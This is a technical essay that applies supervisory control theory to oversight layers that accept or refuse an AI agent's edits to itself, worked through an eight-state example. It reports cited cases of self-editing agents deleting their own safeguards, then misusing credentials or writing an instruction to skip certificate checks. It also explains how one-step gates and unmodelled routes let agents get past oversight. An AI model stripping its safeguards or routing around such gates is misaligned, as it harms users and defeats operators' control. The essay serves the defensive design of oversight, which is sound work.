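# Least restrictive constraints on AI self-modification that still guarantee a safety specification

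## What does it mean to constrain self-modification as little as possible?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the results before choosing again. Some agents can also edit themselves. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to something that governs its later behaviour: its prompt, rules, memory or code, or the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) opens with Alan Turing's 1947 suggestion that a machine able to alter its own instructions could learn from experience.

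An agent that rewrites itself may get better at its work, but it may also remove whatever kept it from doing harm. Its operator can therefore use an external oversight layer to refuse some of the modifications the agent proposes. Which modifications must that layer refuse to guarantee a safety requirement, and can it allow all the others? Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering that began around 1980, answers a question of this form for systems with a known finite model, but only under conditions that real agents partly meet.

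### What present agents can change

Most self-modification today happens in the harness, meaning the prompts, rules, tools and code around a fixed model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built on a 2024 model rewrote its own code for 80 rounds, and its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system in which the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to come up with changes. The agent in *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) can edit its harness during ordinary work. Halfway through a task, it can build itself a diagnostic tool or rewrite the code that selects the model's input.

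In all of these, the model's weights stay fixed, but that is starting to change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a 27-billion-parameter model diagnoses its own failure and edits the weights responsible without a training run. It gains 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had never seen.

Some self-modifications are far easier to inspect and undo than others, so it matters which part of the agent changes. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, the later training that sets its default behaviour, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights after deployment. A reviewer can compare two versions of the self-description line by line and restore the old one. They can also read a memory, but they cannot tell from reading it how strongly it will influence later decisions. They can detect weight changes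 almost only through the agent's behaviour.

Changing one layer can also affect the others. Tallam ran an agent under a self-description that favoured quick, confident answers, let it accumulate memories, and then restored the original description. About two thirds of the shift in behaviour remained. The experiment used only one model family and five test tasks, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere, but the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that reversing an edit also reverses its effects.

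Bad edits can also outlive their cause through inheritance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some poisoned benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates. The self-editing agent responded by writing a standing instruction to skip certificate verification. Later versions inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

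### Two easy answers

The oversight layer could refuse every edit. This keeps the agent safe if it starts out safe and nothing outside its own edits can make it unsafe, but it also gives up all the benefits of self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine would have stayed at its starting score of 20%. Krentsel and colleagues compared their self-editing agent with the same starting harness locked against edits. On new tasks from two benchmarks, the self-editing agent had 35–61% lower model costs, with about the same share of correct results. Most of the edits that a total ban would block are probably harmless.

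Or the oversight layer could refuse only the edits that look harmful when tested. This is closer to current practice, in which a gate accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) shows how such a gate can fail. The agent's instructions held four overlapping safeguards against using another person's login credentials. In one run, a gate that checked for new harm accepted three deletions in a row because the remaining safeguards still blocked the misuse. With the stripped-down harness, the agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs, below the researchers' 5% threshold for harm. A weaker model with the same harness misused them in 57.5% of runs.

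One possible fix is to freeze the safeguards and leave everything else editable. This protects the safeguards, but it can reduce the number of harmless jobs the agent completes. In a simulated operations service that So and colleagues also built, an agent with three steps per job solved 30% of the harmless jobs with all four safeguards in place and 100% with none. An operator of that agent would want to know how many safeguards can be removed, and when.

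Whether a deletion is safe depends on what can happen after it, so edits can't be judged only by how they look now. Some later changes are outside the oversight layer's control. A provider may update the model, or the operator may switch to a cheaper one, without the oversight layer's approval. A rule that constrains self-modification as little as possible would refuse an edit if harm could follow from it even when the oversight layer refused every later edit it could, and would permit it otherwise. Computing such a rule requires a model of everything that can happen and a way to compare two rules by how much they permit.

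### Where supervisory control theory comes from

Around 1980, control engineers had a mature theory for systems described by differential equations, but little theory for systems that move in discrete jumps, such as factories, traffic and databases. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) describes how engineers simulated such systems or adjusted program code by hand until it seemed to work. In 1982, Peter Ramadge, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and W. Murray Wonham published a first version of a control theory for these systems. The response ranged from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists found the use of automata trivial, control engineers found it irrelevant, and one anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal they tried accepted the main paper, which appeared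 in 1987.

Ramadge and Wonham called their device a supervisor because it only prevents events, whereas a controller in the usual sense makes them happen. A supervisor that disables every event it can will often satisfy the specification trivially, so their theory required from the start that the supervised system also keep as much of its behaviour as the specification allows. Forbidding all self-modification is open to the same objection as disabling every event.

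The guarantees have not changed much since. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) lists three for a supervisor computed by the standard method: it meets every requirement in the model, it restricts only the events it has the power to restrict, and it is nonblocking, which means the system can always reach a completed state by some permitted path. According to Wonham and colleagues, industrial uses were still few in 2018, but these included a canal lock in Tilburg and the patient support system of an MRI scanner, which has more than six billion states.

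Control theory has been applied to something close to self-modification. *Synchronous Control of Reconfiguration in Fractal Component-based Systems* (2011) describes automatically generated controllers for rearranging the components of embedded software, and notes that discrete control had been applied to computing systems "only very rarely". *An Empirical Comparison of Formalisms for Modelling and Analysis of Dynamic Reconfiguration* (2016) still described control theory as a relative newcomer to dynamic reconfiguration.

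The nearest precedent is probably *Supervisory Control for Dynamic Feature Configuration in Product Lines* (Thuijsman and Reniers, 2023), which computes supervisors for products whose features can appear or disappear while the product runs, with a coffee machine as the worked example. The supervisor typically can't control these feature changes, and has to keep the rest of the machine within its requirements whatever the configuration becomes. With a self-modifying agent, the supervisor can refuse the changes themselves.

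Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, put a supervisor between a language model and its tools. The supervisor can refuse a tool call and must handle whatever the call returns. This applies supervisory control to an AI agent's actions in the world, but it does not address the agent's edits to itself. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research neglects formal control theory. He lists methods that could help, including optimal, robust and learning-based control, but does not list supervisory control.

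Research on self-modification has mostly developed separately from work on least restrictive constraints. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) assumes an agent that can change itself in any way at any time, and proves that such an agent can be designed to refrain from doing so. The agent refrains because of how it evaluates the future, with no outside layer blocking its changes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats self-modification as the ability to alter the components that govern an agent's own learning and decision-making, and focuses mainly on edits that make the agent harder to correct later.

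Treating each accepted self-modification as an event and the oversight layer as a supervisor joins control theory with research on AI self-modification, two literatures that have had little to do with each other. The theorems of control theory apply to this model without new proofs, but they cannot establish that a given agent behaves like the model.

### An agent with eight states

A small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Take an agent whose harness holds up to three interchangeable safeguards, and which runs on either a strong model, S, or a weak one, W. Its state is the number of safeguards together with the model, so (2,S) means two safeguards and the strong model. That makes eight states. The agent starts at (3,S), and three kinds of event can move it:

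- *d* deletes one safeguard, and is possible whenever there is one to delete.
- *a* adds one safeguard, and is possible whenever there are fewer than three.
- *w* replaces the strong model by the weak one, and is possible whenever the strong model is running. No event brings the strong model back.

The strong model needs at least one safeguard to be safe and the weak model needs at least two, so three of the eight states are unsafe.

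| Model | 3 safeguards | 2 safeguards | 1 safeguard | 0 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (S) | safe, start | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Weak (W) | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

The thresholds are invented, but the credential experiment showed the same pattern. Two of its four safeguards were each sufficient alone under the main model, but none was under the weaker model. The experiment's other two safeguards only reduced the harm, so real safeguards are less uniform than the ones in this example. Real repairs may also be less complete than *a*, which undoes a deletion perfectly.

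In the theory, the plant is the system under supervision, which here is the agent with its environment, before anyone restricts it. An event is one discrete step of the plant, and the theory covers the order of events but not their duration. The example models its plant as a finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and each event possible in it. The rule has sixteen entries, six for *d*, six for *a* and four for *w*.

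A sequence is a finite list of events in order, written without commas, so *dw* is a deletion followed by a replacement of the model. A language is any set of sequences. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), model a plant's behaviour as the language L of all the sequences it can produce, including the empty sequence, written ε. In the example, the sequences of length one are *d* and *w*. The agent cannot start by adding a safeguard (*a*) because there is no room for a fourth. The sequences of length two are *dd*, *da*, *dw* and *wd*. L is infinite because the agent can repeatedly delete a safeguard and put it back, without limit. L is also prefix-closed, which means that if a sequence is in L, so is every shorter sequence it begins with.

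A safety specification requires that something bad never happens, so every violation shows up after finitely many events. It can also be written as a language K, the set of all sequences in L that never enter an unsafe state. The sequences *ddd* and *ddw* both leave K at their third event, *ddd* when it reaches (0,S) and *ddw* when the change of model takes it to (1,W). Once a sequence has left K, no continuation brings it back. A requirement that the agent eventually restore every safeguard it deletes is not a safety specification, because no finite sequence can show that the requirement has failed. The agent might still restore the missing safeguard later.

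An event is controllable if the supervisor can refuse it, and uncontrollable otherwise. In the example, *d* and *a* are controllable because the agent has to submit its edits to the oversight layer, while *w* is uncontrollable because the provider or operator does not have to submit theirs. Ramadge and Wonham give the breakdown of a machine and the loss of a packet in a communication channel as examples of uncontrollable events.

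A supervisor is then a function *f* that takes the sequence of events observed so far and returns the set of events now permitted. The only restriction is that this set must always contain every uncontrollable event. The function may depend on the whole history, not just the present state. Exo, a working system by Krentsel and colleagues, already has a place for a supervisor. Its "guardian", a check outside the editable code, accepts or rejects each new version of the harness and may consult the agent's history to do so. By default, the guardian only checks that the new code builds.

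Under a supervisor *f*, the plant produces a smaller language L(*f*). The empty sequence is in L(*f*). If a sequence *s* is in L(*f*), then *s* followed by an event *e* is in L(*f*) exactly when the plant can produce *e* at that point and *f*(*s*) contains *e*. For the safety specification of the example, a supervisor is correct if L(*f*) lies inside K. There may be no supervisor that keeps the plant inside a given K, since supervisors cannot block some of the events that lead out of K.

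One supervisor permits more than another if its language contains every sequence of the other's and at least one more. The comparison takes no account of how useful the extra sequences are, and it does not count refusals. It also leaves some pairs of supervisors unranked. Consider three:

- The first refuses every deletion. Its language is just ε and *w*.
- The second permits a deletion only as the very first event. Its language has seven sequences: ε, *d*, *w*, *da*, *dw*, *daw* and *dwa*.
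- The third permits a deletion only immediately after the model has changed, with the language ε, *w*, *wd* and *wda*.

All three supervisors are correct because none of these sequences reaches an unsafe state. The two that allow a deletion each permit more than the one that allows none. Neither of those two permits more than the other, because one allows *d* but not *wd*, and the other allows *wd* but not *d*. A supervisor that permits everything would permit more than any of these, but it would not be correct.

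The least restrictive supervisor, also called maximally permissive, is a correct supervisor that permits every sequence that any correct supervisor permits. The two supervisors that allow a deletion are both less permissive than one that allows a single deletion in total, either as the first event or immediately after the model has changed. Its language has nine sequences, all of them safe. But a least restrictive supervisor must be at least as permissive as every other correct supervisor, and nothing so far guarantees that one exists.

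## Which specifications can an oversight layer enforce by refusing modifications?

No supervisor for the eight-state example can achieve the ideal of permitting every safe sequence and nothing else, which would make L(*f*) equal K. Such a supervisor would have to permit *dd*, because two deletions under the strong model lead to the safe state (1,S). The provider could then replace the model (*w*), which leads to the unsafe state (1,W). Since a supervisor cannot refuse *w*, it can prevent *ddw* only by refusing one of the two deletions.

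### Controllable languages

Ramadge and Wonham call a language controllable when no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. Write Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events and K̄ for the set of all prefixes of sequences in K, meaning the sequences themselves and everything they begin with. Then K is controllable when

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

K̄Σᵤ is the set of all permitted sequences extended by one uncontrollable event. Intersecting it with L keeps only the sequences that the plant can produce, and the condition requires that all of these still be permitted. A safety specification contains all its prefixes, so K̄ is just K here. The condition does not restrict controllable events, because the supervisor can refuse them wherever K excludes them.

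In the example, only *w* needs checking. It leads to safe states from (3,S) and (2,S), but from (1,S) it leads to (1,W), so K is not controllable. The condition fails only at (1,S).

The supervisor that permits a single deletion in total has a controllable language. The language has nine sequences, and six of them already contain *w*, which cannot happen twice. The other three are ε, *d* and *da*, and adding *w* to the end of each gives *w*, *dw* and *daw*, which are all in the language.

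### The theorem

In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham proved that, for a nonempty K inside L, a supervisor *f* with L(*f*) = K exists if and only if K is prefix-closed and controllable.

Suppose first that some supervisor *f* achieves K, so L(*f*) = K. Then K is prefix-closed, because a sequence is in L(*f*) only if the sequence one event shorter is too. No uncontrollable event leads out of K either. If *s* is in K and the plant can produce an uncontrollable event *u* after *s*, then *f*(*s*) contains *u*, because every supervisor must permit every uncontrollable event, and so *su* is in L(*f*), which is K.

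For the other direction, suppose K is prefix-closed and controllable. Let *f*(*s*) contain all the uncontrollable events, plus each controllable event *e* for which *se* is in K. We prove that L(*f*) = K by induction on length. Both languages contain ε. Assume they agree on all sequences of length *n*, and add one event *e* to a sequence *s* of length *n*.

- If *se* is in L(*f*), then *s* is in L(*f*) and therefore in K. If *e* is controllable, *f* permits it only because *se* is in K. If *e* is uncontrollable, *se* is in K because K is controllable.
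- If *se* is in K, then *s* is in K and therefore in L(*f*). The plant can produce *se*, and *f* permits *e* by definition, so *se* is in L(*f*).

The second half of the proof also shows how to build a gate, which accepts an edit exactly when the resulting sequence is in K. If K is controllable, this gate achieves it without looking ahead past the proposed edit. If K is not controllable, no gate can achieve it, however much history the gate stores, and the remedy is to choose a smaller K.

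### Why checking the next state fails

A gate that applies this recipe to "avoid unsafe states" accepts the first deletion, which leads to (2,S), and the second, which leads to (1,S). It would refuse a third. Then the provider replaces the model, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state (1,W), even though every edit the gate accepted led to a safe state. The gate in the credential experiment failed in much the same way.

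Checks with short horizons are common. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates runtime monitors as the most practical current safety method for agents, but finds that they give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees.

Looking one event further would fix the eight-state example, but not every case. Suppose a third model, V, needs all three safeguards, and the provider can move the agent from W to V. Then even (2,S) is dangerous, because two replacements in a row lead to (2,V) and the supervisor cannot stop either. Eclipse's *Module 3.2*, part of a course on computing supervisors, describes pushing badness backwards along uncontrollable events, so that a state is bad if an uncontrollable event leads from it to a bad state. The supervisor has to keep the agent out of every state from which a sequence of uncontrollable events, of any length, can lead to an unsafe one. The behavior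 that remains is the largest controllable language inside K.

Sometimes no correct supervisor exists. If an operator deployed the agent at (1,S), *w* could make it unsafe before it proposed any edit, so even a supervisor that refused every edit would not be correct.

### Which events can an oversight layer not refuse?

The theorem assumes that events have already been divided into controllable and uncontrollable ones. In Eclipse, the modeller makes this division with the help of a rule of thumb. Signals that the supervisor receives from sensors or subsystems are generally uncontrollable, and commands that it sends to them are generally controllable. For example, if a machine has a start button, the supervisor cannot stop the operator from pressing the button, but it can keep the motor off.

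In the eight-state example, *w* is uncontrollable only because it doesn't need the oversight layer's approval. An operator who runs the model on their own hardware could make *w* controllable by requiring that approval for each change, though most operators probably have no such rule.

In Gu and Zhu's model, tool call results and human decisions are also uncontrollable. Their main example is an agent that releases software. An incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has started, and if nothing can stop the rollout by then, the release goes live during the freeze. They found that safe deployment requires a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout has begun, which a two-phase rollout provides. The same redesign would work for self-modification. If an accepted edit first runs on trial and needs a second approval to become permanent, the oversight layer has one more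 event to refuse.

People can also change what the agent is allowed to do. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives the assignment of roles and permissions as an example of actions that most enforcement mechanisms can observe but not prevent. If an administrator gives an agent access to production systems, the agent may need more safeguards even though it has not changed.

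Drift through use is harder to classify. An oversight layer can refuse an individual memory entry if the agent has to submit it, but it cannot refuse the gradual effect of many acceptable entries on the agent's behaviour. If drift can change a configuration where one safeguard is enough into one where it is not, it plays the same role in the model as *w*, and the modeller should treat it as uncontrollable.

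### The two ways to get a label wrong

Suppose a modeller labels *w* controllable by mistake. Then there are no uncontrollable events and every prefix-closed language is controllable, so K passes the test. The construction in the proof gives a supervisor that permits *dd* and then refuses *w*, but the provider replaces the model anyway. The equation L(*f*) = K still holds mathematically, but L(*f*) no longer describes what the agent does, so the guarantee is void.

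The opposite mistake, labelling *w* uncontrollable when the operator can in fact block a change of model, does less harm. Any supervisor that is correct under this label is still correct, because if no event in the larger uncontrollable set can lead out of a language, no event in the smaller set can either. The operator only loses permissiveness, in this case the option of allowing *dd* and everything that could have followed it.

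This makes "uncontrollable" the safer label when in doubt, but too much caution can make a correct supervisor impossible. If the modeller also labelled *d* uncontrollable, for example, no supervisor could prevent *ddd*.

Leaving an event out of the model is as bad as wrongly calling it controllable. Gu and Zhu explicitly assume that no action or event bypasses their harness, but a self-modifying agent can easily break that assumption. An agent that has a command line and can write to its own prompt file has two ways to delete a safeguard. One is the event *d*, which goes through the gate. The other has the same effect, but the gate cannot refuse it. The model should include this second route as an uncontrollable event until the operator closes it.

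### Requirements that no monitor can enforce

An oversight layer cannot enforce some requirements even if it can refuse every event. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch the steps of a running program and terminate it when the next step would violate a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and his reasoning also applies to an oversight layer.

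A monitor observes one run at a time, so it can only enforce a policy that each run satisfies or violates by itself. This excludes "the agent edits itself in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it", which compares runs with each other. The monitor also cannot observe future steps, so it must stop a run that violates the policy so far, even if a later step would have corrected the violation. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Together these conditions define a safety property, so no monitor can enforce the earlier requirement that the agent eventually restore every safeguard it deletes.

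A gate that refuses a step and lets the agent try another is milder than a monitor that terminates the program. Schneider notes that adding this milder response does not change which policies are enforceable.

The converse of his result is false, as his own counterexample shows. The policy that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because every violation occurs at a definite time. But no monitor can enforce it, because no monitor can stop the clock. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce the policy by stopping the program. Similarly, an oversight layer for self-modification can enforce "the agent restores a deleted safeguard within ten edits" by refusing the tenth edit unless it restores the safeguard. It cannot permit a deletion and also guarantee that the agent restores the safeguard within ten minutes.

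Basin and colleagues turned this exception into a general condition by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In their setting, a policy is enforceable exactly when every violation can be traced to an action the monitor could have prevented, a program can decide which finite sequences are compliant, and the empty sequence is compliant. The first condition is very close to controllability, although it comes from computer security.

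The time needed to check a specification depends on how it is written. Ramadge and Wonham report that checking controllability takes on the order of *mn* steps when the plant and the specification are deterministic automata with *m* and *n* states, respectively. For nondeterministic automata, which may allow several next states for the same event, Basin and colleagues proved that checking enforceability is PSPACE-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

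Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, updates Schneider's result for AI agents whose tool calls cannot be undone. A gate that must never block a compliant run can enforce exactly those safety policies whose permitted sequences it has the memory to recognise. Some older monitors can also withhold an action and release it later. This lets them enforce policies that Ray's gate cannot, such as "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. An oversight layer for self-modification could often do the same, since it can queue a proposed deletion until the agent submits a replacement safeguard. However, Ray's theorem assumes that every action passes through the gate, so it does not cover events such as *w*.

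### Supervisors that can also force an event

Some oversight layers can act as well as refuse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, lists rollback hooks and compensating actions, which undo or offset an earlier step, among the safeguards in agent deployments. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, add a similar power to the theory by letting the supervisor force certain events, called forcible events, to happen before any others, including uncontrollable ones. Being forcible is separate from being controllable. For example, air traffic control can order a plane to land now but cannot keep it in the air for ever.

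Forcing weakens the condition that K has to meet. For a prefix-closed K, one of two things must hold after every sequence in K:

- no uncontrollable event leads out of K, as before; or
- at least one forcible event stays inside K, and every event that stays inside K is forcible.

The last requirement is needed because forcing an event shuts out every other event. If K also contained a continuation by an ordinary event, the supervisor would lose that continuation and fail to achieve exactly K. Reniers and Cai prove that a supervisor that can force events can achieve a nonempty K if and only if K meets the weaker condition.

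If the oversight layer can force *a*, the restoration of a safeguard, it can fully enforce "Avoid unsafe states", which no supervisor could do by refusing alone. The original condition failed only at (1,S), where three events are possible. The deletion *d* leads to (0,S) and the replacement *w* leads to (1,W), both unsafe. Only *a* stays inside K, and it is forcible, so the second alternative holds at (1,S). The first holds everywhere else. The supervisor permits the second deletion and immediately restores a safeguard.

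This lets the agent pass through (1,S), for instance while it swaps one safeguard for another, but not stay there. Suppose an event *t*, possible in every state, represents finishing a task. At (1,S), *t* is safe, but the supervisor has to force *a* before *w* can occur, so the agent never gets to finish a task there.

It would help more if the provider always announced a replacement before making it. The agent could then work at (1,S) until the announcement, when the supervisor would force *a* and refuse further deletions until the replacement had happened. This depends on the restoration finishing before the new model starts. Treating *a* as forcible assumes that it does, and an operator would have to establish this by measurement.

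In practice, most rollback also differs from forcing in its timing. A rollback that runs after a check has found a problem may limit the damage, but it comes too late to satisfy a safety specification. The sequence *ddwa*, for example, ends in the safe state (2,W) but passes through the unsafe state (1,W) first. The rollback also has to work, and if a forced *a* undid as little as restoring the self-description did in Tallam's experiment, it might not lead back to (2,S).

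Tong and Cai (2026) use emergency shutdown as their example of a forced event in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*. Shutdown is probably more dependable than repair, but at (1,S) it would have to happen before the agent did any work there. An operator would usually do better to refuse the second deletion.

Forcing also complicates the idea of a least restrictive supervisor. When several forcible events would each keep the agent safe, the supervisor can list them all as acceptable, but only one can happen first. Reniers and Cai show that a least restrictive supervisor exists if such a list counts as permitting every event on it. If the supervisor must name a single event to force, a least restrictive supervisor generally doesn't exist.

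## Why is there one least restrictive rule, and how is it computed?

If a supervisor observes every event and can only refuse events, a least restrictive supervisor exists whenever any correct one does. This is because for any two correct supervisors, there is another correct supervisor that permits every sequence either of them permits.

The eight-state example contains a case of this. One supervisor, Early, permits a deletion only as the first event, and another, Late, permits a deletion only immediately after the model has changed. The union of their languages is exactly the nine sequences allowed by the supervisor that permits a single deletion in total, and that supervisor is also correct.

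### The union of controllable languages

Let M be the union of any finite or infinite collection of controllable languages. Suppose *s* is a prefix of some sequence in M, and *u* is an uncontrollable event that the plant can produce after *s*. That sequence belongs to at least one language N in the collection. Since N is controllable, *su* is a prefix of a sequence in N. This sequence is also in M, so M is controllable.

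Any specification K contains at least one controllable language, the empty language, which is controllable because it has no sequence that an uncontrollable event could extend. The union of all the controllable languages inside K also lies inside K, is controllable by the argument above, and contains each of them. *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1987) calls this union the supremal controllable sublanguage of K. If K contains every prefix of its sequences, as a safety specification does, then its supremal controllable sublanguage does too, because adding any missing prefixes would give another controllable language inside K, and the union already contains all of those.

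The language of any correct supervisor is controllable and lies inside K, so it also lies inside the supremal controllable sublanguage of K. If that sublanguage is not empty, then by Ramadge and Wonham's theorem some supervisor achieves it exactly, and this supervisor is least restrictive. If it is empty, as it is for an agent deployed at (1,S), no correct supervisor exists, because every supervisor permits at least ε.

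Any two least restrictive supervisors have the same language, because each language must contain the other. But Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, point out that the supervisors can still differ on whether they permit events that the plant cannot currently produce. At (3,S), for example, permitting *a* has no effect, because there is no room for a fourth safeguard.

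The argument relies on the supervisor observing every event. If some modifications are hidden, there may be several best supervisors that permit different things.

An operator who combines supervisors must also combine their languages, not just their verdicts. Suppose the operator runs Early and Late together and accepts an edit whenever either would. Early permits the agent to delete a safeguard, the provider replaces the model, and Late then permits a second deletion because the model has just changed. The agent is now in the unsafe state (1,W), although each supervisor is correct by itself. Late is correct only because it would have refused the first deletion, so *dw* never occurs when Late runs alone. An operator with several approved gates could easily make this mistake. A proper combination counts a supervisor's verdict only while that supervisor would have permitted the history so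 far.

### The algorithm

Wonham and Ramadge compute the supremal controllable sublanguage by applying the same operation to K over and over until the result stops changing. They prove that this takes finitely many steps if finite automata can describe the languages involved. The procedure is easier to follow on states:

1. Start with the set X of all safe states.
2. Remove from X every state from which a single uncontrollable event leads out of X.
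3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The procedure must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state. If the starting state is still in X at the end, the least restrictive supervisor permits a controllable event exactly when it leads to a state in X.

The resulting supervisor is correct because the agent cannot leave the final set X. No uncontrollable event leads out of X, and the supervisor blocks every controllable event that would.

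The computed supervisor is also least restrictive, because no correct supervisor lets the agent reach a removed state. Suppose one did, and the state was removed in round five. Then an uncontrollable event leads from it to a state that is unsafe or was removed in an earlier round. If that state is not yet unsafe, the same reasoning applies to it, so a chain of at most five uncontrollable events leads to an unsafe state, and the supervisor cannot block any of them. Every correct supervisor therefore keeps the agent inside X, and the computed supervisor permits every event that does so.

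In the eight-state example, X starts as the five safe states (3,S), (2,S), (1,S), (3,W) and (2,W). The only uncontrollable event, *w*, leads out of X only from (1,S), so the first round removes that state. The second round removes no states, because *w* still leads from (3,S) and (2,S) into X and cannot occur once the weak model is running.

Four states remain. The supervisor always lets the agent add a missing safeguard, but lets it delete one only when all three are present.

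| Rule | Deletions permitted from the start | States the agent can reach | Unsafe state reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total freeze | none | (3,S), (3,W) | no |
| Least restrictive | one, and one more after each repair | (3,S), (2,S), (3,W), (2,W) | no |
| Next-state check | two in a row | (3,S), (2,S), (1,S), (3,W), (2,W), (1,W) | yes, by *ddw* |

For every length *n*, the least restrictive supervisor permits *n* + 1 sequences, because the agent alternates between deleting and adding and can change model at most once, at any point. It permits every sequence that the supervisor with nine sequences permits, as well as others such as *dad*, where the agent deletes a safeguard, restores it and deletes one again. The next-state check permits even more sequences, but it is not correct.

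The least restrictive rule can also be the total freeze. Suppose again that the provider can move the agent from W to a third model, V, which needs all three safeguards. This adds (3,V) to the previous five safe states. The first round removes (1,S), as before, and also (2,W), because the change to V would lead to (2,V). The state (2,S) stays in X for now, since *w* leads from it to (2,W), which was still in X when the round began. The second round removes (2,S). Only the three states with all safeguards remain, so the supervisor has to refuse every deletion, even while the agent runs on S and is two changes away from V.

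### Specifications with memory

Some specifications depend on how the agent reached its present state. One example is "The agent never deletes two safeguards in a row", since the state (2,S) does not show whether the last event was a deletion. The modeller can add a second automaton with three states: the last event was a deletion, the last event was not a deletion, or the agent has already broken the rule. Running it together with the plant gives a combined model of at most 24 states, and the procedure can treat those where the agent has broken the rule as unsafe.

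Ehlers and colleagues prove that a supervisor solves the original problem if and only if it solves the combined problem produced by this construction. They also prove that in the combined model the least restrictive supervisor's decisions depend only on the present state, so an oversight layer built this way doesn't have to search the full log of edits each time the agent proposes one. Gu and Zhu take the same approach to tool calls, doing the computation before deployment so that at run time their gate looks up the present state in a table.

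The supervisor's behaviour in states that it should never see can also matter. *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes*, by Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, notes that the classical theory leaves this behaviour open, because the sequences that lead to those states cannot occur if the model is right. The paper's method finds every state from which control is possible, including those the supervised agent would normally never reach. Suppose the agent deletes a safeguard through an unmodelled route and ends up at (1,S). If it then adds a safeguard before the provider changes the model, it returns to (2,S), and a supervisor that looks at the actual state can resume normal control. The paper lets the supervisor permit everything while the agent is outside the controllable states, but the operator of a self-modifying agent would do better to permit only *a* there.

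### Making sure that work can still finish

If any supervisor is correct for a safety specification, then the one that refuses everything it can is correct too, because every other supervisor permits at least as much. Ehlers and colleagues observe that this makes it trivial to find out whether a correct supervisor exists, since only the most restrictive one has to be checked. But the most restrictive supervisor may leave the agent unable to do its job.

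This is why the theory also requires a supervisor to be nonblocking. The modeller marks some states as completed, for example because the agent has finished a job there, and the supervisor must always leave a way to reach one. Combining supervisors preserves this property as well. If every state in each of two sets has a path to a completed state that stays inside its set, then every state in their union has such a path too, because the same path still works. So there is still a largest set with all the required properties, and a unique least restrictive behaviour.

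To find it, the algorithm first removes states from which an uncontrollable event leads out of X, until no such states remain. It then removes states from which no path inside X leads to a completed state. This second removal may leave a remaining state with an uncontrollable event that leads out of X, so the algorithm repeats both steps until neither removes anything.

What happens in the example depends on where the agent can complete its work:

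- **Only with exactly two safeguards.** The completed states are (2,S) and (2,W). All four states survive, because the agent can get from (3,S) or (3,W) to a completed state by deleting one safeguard. The total freeze is still safe, but it is now blocking, since it leaves the agent with three safeguards for ever.
- **Only at (1,S).** The first removal takes out (1,S), as before. None of the other four states has a path to a completed state inside X, so the second removal takes them all. Nothing survives, and no correct supervisor exists.
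- **Only at (2,S).** Again the first removal takes out (1,S). The second takes out (3,W) and (2,W), because no event brings the strong model back. Now *w* leads from (3,S) and (2,S) out of X, so the next removal takes those too, and again nothing survives.

In the last case, the agent could complete its work at (2,S) without ever being unsafe, as long as the provider didn't change the model. But the provider may change it at any time, and then the agent could never complete anything again. An empty result like this means the operator has to change the system, because no gate would be good enough.

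Requiring the oversight layer's approval for each change of model would make *w* controllable. If the agent can complete its work only at (1,S), the algorithm then keeps (3,S), (2,S) and (1,S). It still removes (3,W) and (2,W), even though both are safe, because the agent cannot finish its work from either state. The least restrictive supervisor therefore permits the first two deletions and refuses every change of model. The provider or the operator may not want this, but any supervisor that permitted a change of model would be unsafe or blocking.

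A nonblocking supervisor only guarantees that the agent *can* finish. According to Schmuck and colleagues, the theory assumes that the plant will eventually complete its work if the supervisor leaves it a way to do so. That assumption is reasonable for many machines, but a language model might keep editing itself and never finish anything, and a supervisor that can only refuse edits cannot make it stop and finish.

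### How much the computation costs

For a model with N states and E kinds of event, each round checks at most N × E transitions, and at most N rounds remove anything. So the algorithm for safety takes on the order of N²E steps, and the number of steps stays polynomial when the nonblocking requirement is added. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) describes the problem as easy when the supervisor observes everything, but shows that it becomes intractable if the supervisor must have as few states as possible. Such a supervisor would probably be the easiest to inspect.

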